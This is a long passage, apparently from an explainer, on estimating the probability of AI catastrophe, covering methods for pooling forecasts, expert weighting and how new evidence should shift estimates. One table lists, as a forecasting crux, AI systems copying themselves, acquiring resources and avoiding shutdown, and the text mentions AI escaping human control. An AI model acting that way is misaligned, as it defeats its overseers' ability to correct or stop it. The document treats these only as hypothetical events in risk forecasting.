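The highest of these estimates is about 39,000 times the lowest when both are expressed as odds. Laplace's rule doesn't remove the earlier problem with counting either, because it assumes that every value of the unknown chance is equally likely before the cases are considered.

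Each reference class also has a particular weakness. Humans lived through nearly all of the 3,000 centuries without any technology that could have killed them all, and nobody would be here to record an extinction if one had happened. Most inventions were tools that did nothing until a person used them. The older humanlike species didn't design or test their successors, and some may have gradually evolved into the newer species rather than being wiped out. Langosco prefers the class of first attempts at difficult projects, which often fail, but people can build another rocket after a failed launch.

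LessWrong users call arguing over which reference class to use "reference class tennis" and, according to Alexander, insist that the only way to win is not to take part. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. Cowen's comparison with the printing press is also an analogy, so the complaint applies to both sides.

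People who need a fallback can still use more than one class by weighting each by how likely it is to be the right comparison. If Dora gives a 20% chance that superintelligence is relevantly like a successor species and an 80% chance that it is like earlier inventions, the weighted average is about 19%. If she gives the successor species only 5%, the average is about 5.6%. Both results are close to the weight she gave the successor species, because the inventions contribute less than one percentage point.

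Choosing that weight is easier than choosing a fallback directly, because it depends on things people can investigate. A superintelligence would be more like a successor species if it acted on its own goals, could keep itself running without human help, and competed with people for resources. One that stayed idle until given a task and that people could switch off would be more like an invention.

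## How should differing estimates be combined?

Dora combined two reference classes by taking a weighted average. The same formula can combine several people's estimates, but it is only one way of *pooling*, or turning several probabilities into one. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 10% and 90%.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by how many there are | 33.4% |
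| Median | Take the middle one | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the n odds, take the nth root, and convert back to a probability | 9.1% |

For the last row, the odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. Their product is 1/999, whose cube root is almost exactly 0.1, or odds of 1 to 10. That is a probability of 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Averaging the three log-odds (−3.00, −0.95 and +0.95) gives the same answer.

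### When each formula is right

The arithmetic mean is right when exactly one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose one surveyor gives a cottage a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another gives it 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3 million, which would make the cottage seem safe. But the first surveyor may well be right, so nobody should sleep there, and the arithmetic mean of 25% reflects that risk.

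The geometric mean is suitable when forecasters are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to overestimate it by a given factor as to underestimate it by that factor. If three forecasters give 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 270, and 90% of it comes from the highest estimate.

Using the median requires assuming only that errors are equally likely in either direction. One strange answer has little effect on the median, but the median also discards information. If the lowest forecaster in the table switched from 0.1% to one in a billion, the median would still be 10%.

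Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also like that it gives the same result whether we pool estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 90%, and then both see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't. Their estimates rise to 25% and 96.4%. The geometric mean of odds gives 75% in either order, while the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 75% if we pool first and 60.7% if we pool afterwards.

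The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the other side, and its author has replied that evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. Suppose the observation had a 60% chance in worlds headed for doom and a 20% chance in the others. The pessimist gave it a 56% chance overall and the optimist 24%, so the pessimist should now get 70% of the weight. The weighted mean is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 96.4%, which is 75% again. This reply seems good, so we can't choose between the two formulas on consistency alone.

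The geometric mean has done a little better in practice. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of formula. But these forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, so the comparison can't show which formula works best for the much smaller probabilities that some people assign to AI catastrophe.

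With such small probabilities, the geometric mean can depend heavily on one person. If the forecaster at 0.1% had said 0.0001%, the pooled estimate would have fallen from 9.1% to 1%. If they had said exactly 0%, their odds of zero would have made the product zero, and therefore the pooled estimate too, whatever the others thought. Similarly, a single answer of 100% would have made the pooled estimate 100%.

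A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts who use it have to drop the zeros or replace them, and both choices affect the result. Dropping seven zeros from the forecasts of AI extinction in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left 156 forecasts. Expressed as yearly risks, these had an arithmetic mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean was about 22 times the geometric mean of the same forecasts.

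### Should a pooled forecast be more extreme?

Two forecasts of 67% can sometimes justify a combined forecast of 75%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, both land heads, and each expert then gives heads a 67% chance on the next flip. Someone who knew about both flips would say 75%, but any average of the two experts' forecasts is still 67%.

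If the experts had watched the same flip, the correct combined estimate would have been two thirds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes more generally that averaging works when forecasters have much the same evidence, but that when their evidence is separate, the method should be closer to adding the evidence together.

*Extremizing* is the usual correction. It moves a pooled probability p closer to 0 or 1:

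t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log-odds by a, so any value of a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. The first reason is the end-of-scale effect described earlier, which pulls the mean towards 50%. The second is that forecasters hedge towards 50% when they know they are missing information. Each is right to do so, but the group as a whole has some of the information that each member lacks.

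On 80 yes-or-no questions about world events, the best value of a for the mean forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert and 3.08 among the rest. The experts' Brier score improved from 0.187 to 0.148. The median needed less correction, with values of 1.78 and 2.34, because the end-of-scale effect barely changes it. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each value after the outcomes were known. But *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also found that a one-parameter formula of this type beat several common methods on 69 geopolitical events.

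Applying such a correction automatically to p(doom) would be a mistake. A factor of 1.78 would lower the machine-learning researchers' median from 5% to 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' figure, without any new information about AI.

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) show in a model where each expert sees part of a common pool of evidence. The more the experts know between them, and the less their knowledge overlaps, the more extreme the pooled forecast should be. In a 2015 version of the paper, they add that the average forecast from a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and have already shared what they know. Most people who have thought carefully about their p(doom) have read many of the same arguments, and the tournament's participants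 spent months discussing theirs, so both groups resemble the superforecaster team more than the two experts with separate coins.

The formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, when it should push them away from wherever the forecasters started. Suppose two people both begin at 1%, and separate evidence takes each of them to 5%. Each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 5.2, so the combined evidence multiplies them by 27, and the joint probability is 22%. If both had begun at 50%, the same two answers of 5% would combine to 0.3%. People disagree widely about the right starting point for AI catastrophe, so they won't agree even on whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate.

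Sometimes the best value of a is below 1, which makes the forecast more moderate. Baron and colleagues later found such cases, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. Estimates of p(doom) could easily be much too extreme as well.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Estimates are harder to pool when people disagree about each step of a longer argument. For *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 readers of online AI risk forums, asking for the probability of each of six steps, based on Carlsmith's, from the invention of artificial general intelligence to a catastrophe caused by a system out of human control. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, while the same people's direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%.

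Bates then treated the answers to each step as a range of possible values. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked a random person's answer for each of the six steps, so that one run could combine different people's answers, and multiplied the six together. The geometric mean of odds across these runs was 1.6%. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, though about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

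A two-step chain shows where the low number comes from. Suppose half the respondents give each step 90% and the other half give it 10%. Picking an answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are 9% or lower, although the average answer for each step is 50%. A single low answer is enough to make the product low, because if one step gets 10%, the total can't exceed 10% even if the other gets 100%.

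The arithmetic mean of the four results is 25%, the product of 50% and 50%. In Bates's simulation, the mean was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure.

Someone who has to make a decision needs the mean. Suppose you win a game only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean of these is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If you gain $80 for winning and lose $20 for losing, your expected gain is $5 at 25%, but at 9% you have an expected loss of $11. A person who played many times, with a new pair of coins each time, would gain about $5 per game.

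To defend looking at the whole distribution, Bates gave the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that the chance is 50% if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The owner would want to replace the wiring if Smith did it and do almost nothing otherwise, so it is well worth finding out. That's a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. Until the owner finds out, though, the fair price of insurance depends on the 10%.

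Another problem is that the spread Bates measured reflects how much the respondents disagreed with each other, which can be very different from how uncertain each of them was. Suppose every respondent thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to align or nearly impossible to align. They would all answer 50%, and the simulation would find no spread. If instead half were sure it is easy and half were sure it is nearly impossible, the spread would be very large.

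Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. In the two-step example, suppose the people who say 90% for one step also say 90% for the other. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% for half of them and 1% for the rest, so the mean is 41% instead of 25%. In the survey, Bates got a mean of about 17% by multiplying each respondent's own six answers, compared with 9.7% from the random combinations, though missing answers may explain some of the difference.

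The essay also shows that a few very low answers can dominate a chain of multiplied steps. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step raised the 1.6% to about 7%. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists the essay among the winners of a $25,000 third prize, and notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. For anyone who wants to act on these 42 people's collective estimate, 17% is a better summary than 1.6%.

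### When a minority theory supplies most of the total

A single person weighing several rival theories about AI faces the same choice of formula. Suppose Harriet gives 5% to a theory under which catastrophe is nearly certain, 70% to one under which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one under which it has almost no chance. Only one of these theories can be right, so she should use the weighted mean, which is about 5% + 0.7% + 0%, or 5.7%. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the first theory, which she thinks is 95% likely to be false.

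Taking the mean seems wrong to many people, and a thought experiment about a cosmologist makes it seem worse. A journalist asks him how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He says he has no idea. When pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The journalist takes the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist sees a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. The cosmologist is horrified, because his median was 10⁻⁵⁰.

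Suppose he could then use a device that would permanently prevent a shutdown of the simulation but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If he went by the mean of the estimates, he should use it. Hardly anyone would, and the person who proposed the example suspects that taking the mean gives too much weight to dangers that nobody can disprove. Astronomers have studied asteroids well enough to put the chance of a dinosaur-killing impact this century at around one in a million. Nobody can study the beings who might be running a simulation, so there is no similar evidence to lower estimates of the danger they pose.

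The journalist's arithmetic is right, but the cosmologist didn't believe his own numbers. Nine tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the top range, which he gave 1% only because he was dividing his credence evenly. His lower limit was just as arbitrary. If he had lowered it to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the mean would have fallen tenfold, to about 1 in 2,300.

But if Harriet has thought about the pessimistic theory and sincerely gives it a 5% chance, she would be mistaken to ignore it because it is probably false, just as the homeowner would be mistaken to ignore Smith. She should, however, examine the 5% more carefully than anything else in her estimate. Raising it to 10% would bring her total to about 10.7%, while doubling the risk under her favorite theory from 1% to 2% would add only 0.7 points.

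Someone combining estimates also has to include unlikely theories on both sides of a decision. For example, a person who considers bombing a foreign data center because they give a 1% chance to the theory that it will kill everyone should also count the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war and the chance that it merely moves the project somewhere more secret.

### Weighting people by their tested accuracy

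The mean of several people's estimates has a similar weakness, since one careless answer can account for most of it. One remedy is to give more weight to people who have been accurate before. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's *Classical Model*, which engineers and scientists use when data are scarce.

Each expert answers the questions of interest together with *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall into the four ranges, in order.

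A *calibration score* measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. With N seed questions, let s be the share of true answers that fell into a range and p the share that should have done so. The organizers calculate

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

adding over the four ranges, and then ask how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to get a total at least this large by chance. That probability is the score. An *information score* rewards narrower ranges. As Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the two scores combine into one for each expert, and these determine the weights:

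weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The pooled estimate is then the weighted mean of what the experts said.

Calibration strongly affects the weights. An expert whose 20 answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times into the four ranges gets a calibration score of about 0.62. Another expert, whose ranges were too narrow, has answers that fall 5 times into each and scores about 0.00014. If their information scores are equal, the first expert gets about 4,500 times the weight of the second.

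Cooke and Louis Goossens reviewed 45 studies and found that these weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the results by the method's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A later comparison that tested the weights on other questions still favored them in 26 of 33 studies.

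For p(doom), the main difficulty is finding seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the classical method probably needs more than ten, and they have to test the skill that the real question requires. Organizers could easily write enough short-run questions about computer chips or benchmark results, but weights based on them would mostly be noise, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with views about extinction.

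Errors on seed questions about AI also tend to be correlated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can score terribly when one shared anomaly affects many of the questions. That could easily have happened with the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, because Cooke's formula would have counted each miss as a separate failure. The paper also reports older criticisms that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the organizers choose.

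### Reporting a range or a set of probabilities

If people can't agree on the formula or the weights, the simplest alternative to a single combined number is to report how the forecasts are spread. For the tournament's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, that means giving the range of the middle 90% and the number of forecasts of zero as well as the median, which was about 1% with the zeros excluded. Readers can then weigh the forecasts in whatever way suits their purpose.

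One person can also have a range of probabilities. Someone might bet on an event at odds that imply 1%, and against it at odds that imply 10%, but refuse both sides of any bet in between. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this case to discuss how to turn such an interval into one number. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Philosophers who defend *imprecise probabilities* would say the person doesn't need to choose one number, because the evidence may support every number between 1% and 10% equally well.

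A decision can often be made without combining the estimates. The $80 billion safety program discussed earlier was worth its cost at any risk above 1 in 10,000, so the forecasters at 0.1%, 10% and 90% would all approve of it. If a measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%, the choice of average matters, because the arithmetic mean of 33.4% is above that threshold while the median and the geometric mean are below it. Reporting all three forecasts shows readers that the decision depends on how much they trust the forecaster at 90%.

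The drawback of a set of estimates is that it can't guide a decision when the estimates disagree, and people still have to act. A range can also be too wide to be useful, such as "between 0% and 100%", which is always true. Someone who has to choose should take a weighted mean of the estimates and state the weights, so that anyone who would weight the forecasters differently can recalculate it.

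## How should new evidence move the estimate?

Anyone with a p(doom), whether their own or a pooled one, will have to revise it as new AI systems appear and test results come in. Their credence today has to equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This follows from the law of total probability, which also gave the correction for model error.

In 2023 Carlsmith illustrated the rule with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that the new model will be frighteningly capable, which would put their p(doom) at 50%, and a 20% chance that it won't, which would put it at 10%. Their p(doom) today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They can be 80% confident that they will become more worried, and the rule allows this because the likely rise of 8 points is balanced by the unlikely fall of 32.

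The rule forbids a change that the person could have expected on average. For example, before GPT-6 exists, someone might guess that a frightening version of it would raise their estimate to only 20%, which makes their estimate today 18%. Then they use the model, and their estimate rises to 50%. Carlsmith thinks such changes happen because a distant danger feels abstract.

He found a similar mistake in his own work. His 5% estimate for catastrophe by 2070 included a 65% chance that people would build advanced systems capable of seeking power by then. To be consistent, he would have to put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% if such systems arrived. He realized he would be far more frightened than that, and raised his estimate.

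### How much more worried can a person expect to become?

The rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. Let p be a person's credence now, and let q be the chance that it will ever reach k times p. Consider their credence when it first reaches that level, or at the end if it never does. It is at least kp in the first case and at least zero in the second, so its average is at least q × kp. The rule requires that average to equal p, so q can be at most 1/k.

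A person whose estimate is 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applied this limit to Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, which should have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%.

Skeptics can use the limit to check their own estimates. A skeptic might say that their p(doom) is below 0.1% and will stay there until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for danger. If they see a 10% chance of such a paper and would go above 1% on reading it, their p(doom) should already be above 0.1%. The same limit applies to pessimists' credence in survival. Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% leaves a 0.01% chance of survival, so he should see at most a 1% chance of his p(doom) ever dropping to 99%.

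The new number can be right even if the change breaks the limit. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled within about a year, and in 2021 he should have thought a rise that large less than 50% likely. He said he might have seen enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but also that his first number might just have been wrong. Someone who jumps from 0.1% to 10% is in the same position. If they chose the 0.1% carelessly, staying near it for consistency would prolong the mistake.

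### Frequent small changes and rare large ones

An estimate of 95% can rise by at most five points but can fall by as many as 95. If someone at 95% sees a 90% chance that next year's news will raise their estimate to 98%, then in the remaining 10% of cases it must fall to 68%, because the possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the current one (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%). The fall is a ninth as likely as the rise, so it must be nine times as large. Likewise, for someone at 1%, a 90% chance of falling to 0.5% must be balanced by a 10% chance of rising to 5.5%.

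People should usually expect new evidence to move them toward what they already think is true, so a pessimist who finds most news discouraging or an optimist who finds most of it reassuring isn't necessarily biased.

There are exceptions, and AI may be one. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is going down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

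Ana, from the first section, is in a similar position. Her p(doom) by 2100 is 20%, because she gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving and a 25% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. As its arrival becomes more certain, her estimate should rise toward 25%. But if her estimate is 60% when it arrives, she must have learned something else as well, or she never really believed the 25%.

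Estimates can also fall predictably. Suppose someone is sure that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year through 2050, if humanity has survived to the start of that year, and no chance afterwards. At the end of 2026, 24 dangerous years remain, so their p(doom) is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4%. If humanity survives, it falls to 20.6% at the end of 2027, 13.1% at the end of 2036 and zero at the end of 2050.

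This person can write down the whole decline in advance without breaking the rule, because each year there is a 99% chance that the estimate falls slightly and a 1% chance that it jumps to 100%. For 2027, the average is 0.99 × 20.6% + 0.01 × 100%, which is 21.4% again.

### What survivors can learn

If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record the estimate's jump to 100%, so anyone who looks up these estimates in 2051 will find that they fell every year and that extinction never came. The average estimate falls across the futures with survivors. The rule that today's estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of future estimates therefore holds only if we also count the futures without them. Survivors who forget this could conclude that 21.4% was too high, but a correct estimate of 21.4% would produce the same record almost four times in five.

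Years without a catastrophe are evidence for a lower yearly risk. If someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, ten safe years have a 90% chance if the risk is 1% and a 35% chance if it is 10%. After ten safe years, their credence in the 10% risk should fall from 50% to 28%.

The strongest evidence of a high risk would be a record of several extinctions, but the historical record can't include any disaster that would have left no observers. Ćirković and colleagues (2010) called this gap the "anthropic shadow." People estimating the risk therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, such as near misses and tests of dangerous abilities.

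### Lopsided news or a biased reader?

In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone say, roughly, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Unlike the asymmetry near 0% and 100%, this one breaks the rule. If the person at 95% discounts good news and falls to 85% instead of 68%, the average of their later credences is 96.7%, so they can expect to become more pessimistic on average, whatever the world is like. Optimists can make the opposite mistake. If someone at 1% rises to 2% after bad news that should have taken them to 5.5%, their average is 0.65%.

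The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that can expose such habits from a record of someone's changing probabilities. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

For anyone who follows the rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Let p be the credence now, r the credence later, and E an average over the possibilities. Because E[r] = p, the expected movement, E[(r − p)²], simplifies to E[r²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p − p² − E[r − r²], simplifies to the same expression.

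The unbiased person at 95% passes the test because their expected movement and expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.0081. The person who discounts good news fails it, with an expected movement of 0.0018 and an expected fall in uncertainty of 0.0171. Their estimate moves too little to justify how much more certain they become.

*Excess movement* is the opposite fault, in which estimates swing a lot without settling. Carlsmith's estimate once varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Each swing adds 0.0081 to the movement, and a person at 10% has only 0.09 of uncertainty to lose, so they shouldn't expect to make a dozen such swings in a lifetime. Grace suggested a forgiving explanation, which is that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. If that's right, the average of someone's answers over several weeks is probably a better estimate than their answer on any one day.

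The equality holds only on average, so one person's record on one question can fail the test by bad luck. A fair test of p(doom)s would need series of dated estimates from many people, and few people have published one.

### Two months of argument

It seems that two people with the same evidence should be able to reach the same estimate by talking. Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this for rational people who start with identical priors. Once they have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality, the estimates must be equal. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and people who disagree about AI often seem to have started with very different priors.

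In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters did not change each other's estimates much in four months. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as the rule requires, but less so if they had looked for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong.

Some readers of the tournament's results explained them more charitably, saying that the participants hadn't engaged enough with the other side. Partly to test this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a collaboration in 2023 between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups debated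 online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent, during which they had to summarize the opponent's view.

Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to GPT-4 rather than to anything the skeptics had said. Only one clearly cited a point about the evidence, which was the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived.

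Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did. Small changes are also common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

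The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. For a few dozen of these, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and their p(doom) if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues used those answers to calculate the p(doom) if it didn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: p(doom) if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: p(doom) if yes / if no |
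|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

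These figures are all medians, and each can come from a different person, so the figures in a row don't have to average to the group's overall estimate.

The question about AI copying itself was one of the best for narrowing the disagreement. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Skeptics at 0.1% could hardly have expected to contribute more to this narrowing, because the 1/k limit gives them at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

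Several popular topics mattered even less. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate based on whether AI speeds up economic growth by 2030, whether the subject becomes politicized, or whether governments require companies to test models before release.

Each group cared a lot about whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. This is reasonable if those experts would do so only after seeing something important. It could also stop a group from changing its view, because everyone is waiting for someone else to go first.

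The groups disagreed less about the long run. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

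The last event in the table has since happened. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, including some posed by Paul Erdős. By the medians from 2023, such a result should make the concerned group slightly less worried and the skeptics slightly more. A concerned person might think such AI could help with alignment research, while a skeptic might conclude that AI is becoming powerful sooner than they expected. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say whether these were the participants' reasons.

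### Finding questions that would change minds

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change someone's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this with the logarithmic score. Suppose a person's p(doom) is 25%, and they see a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Their expected score is −0.562 if they never learn whether the event happens and −0.533 if they do. Learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen would raise the score to zero, so the answer to the question supplies about 5% of the information they lack. The best question for the median concerned participant was about this informative, and the best for the median skeptic supplied nearly 10%.

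In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event, usually by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. The interviewee then assumed the event had happened and named another for a later date, such as 2050, and so on. The result is a tree whose branches show how the estimate would change at each step.

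The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. One question was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their p(doom).

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It supplied 6.3% of the missing information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

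These figures come from eight people, all fairly skeptical about AI risk, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Forecasting platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction, so improving on their questions is a modest achievement. Both experts and superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts found questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did. A list of questions that would change one group's minds might therefore do little to change the other's.

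### When rival theories predict the same present

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in public arguments about AI. It used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts and differed mostly over what will happen and what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed about the present state of the technology but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. The analysis covers only what guests said on one podcast, but it suggests why learning more about today's AI often doesn't settle the argument.

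The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that new evidence can't settle the probability of AI catastrophe. It calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework arrives at roughly the same number from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because everyone accepts the same physics, and new observations of the orbit bring all estimates together. According to the essay, the probability of AI catastrophe isn't canonical because a theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety can both fit everything that has happened so far.

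Evidence doesn't change the odds between two theories if both predicted it equally well. If one person starts at 9 to 1 in favor of the theory that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts at 9 to 1 against it, both will still hold those odds after years of seeing only such evidence.

One critic replied with another asteroid example, in which intelligent aliens live on a planet that has never been hit by anything and see a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The impact would be unprecedented, but the aliens could use physics to predict what would happen. The critic thought that people likewise know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could use that knowledge to settle the question of AI risk.

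The essay accepts the point about the aliens because the aliens have already tested the relevant physics on other objects. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. "Unprecedented" is therefore the wrong word for the problem, which is whether anyone has tested the theory behind the forecast.

The author's answer assumes that the rival theories predict the same present, but the 2023 collaboration suggests that they don't. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and the skeptics gave 1%. Someone who started with 50% confidence in each group's view of AI would have reason to raise the concerned group's share to 96% if evaluators reported this by 2030, and to lower it to 43% if they didn't. The evidence can therefore favor one side, but it would not settle which group is right about 2100, since accuracy on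 short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to views about extinction.

The essay also goes too far in saying that even a thousand years of safe AI would not override people's starting beliefs. If the chance of catastrophe were a constant 1% each year, the probability of a thousand safe years would be about 1 in 23,000, so those years would be strong evidence for no risk over a constant 1% risk. The claim is right only about theories on which the danger always lies ahead, such as one that expects nothing to go wrong until AI reaches a level it hasn't reached yet.

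Its point about definitions is stronger. If doom means the *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite record can confirm it, because humanity might still recover later. Defining doom as extinction by 2100 avoids this problem.

Even when theories predict different events, people may disagree about what an event means. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a company releasing a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. This would widen the disagreement between someone who expects AI to escape human control and someone who expects institutions to adapt. The first would raise their estimate of the risk, seeing evidence that AI's abilities are outrunning safety work, while the second would lower theirs, seeing a warning that will prompt regulation before anything worse happens.

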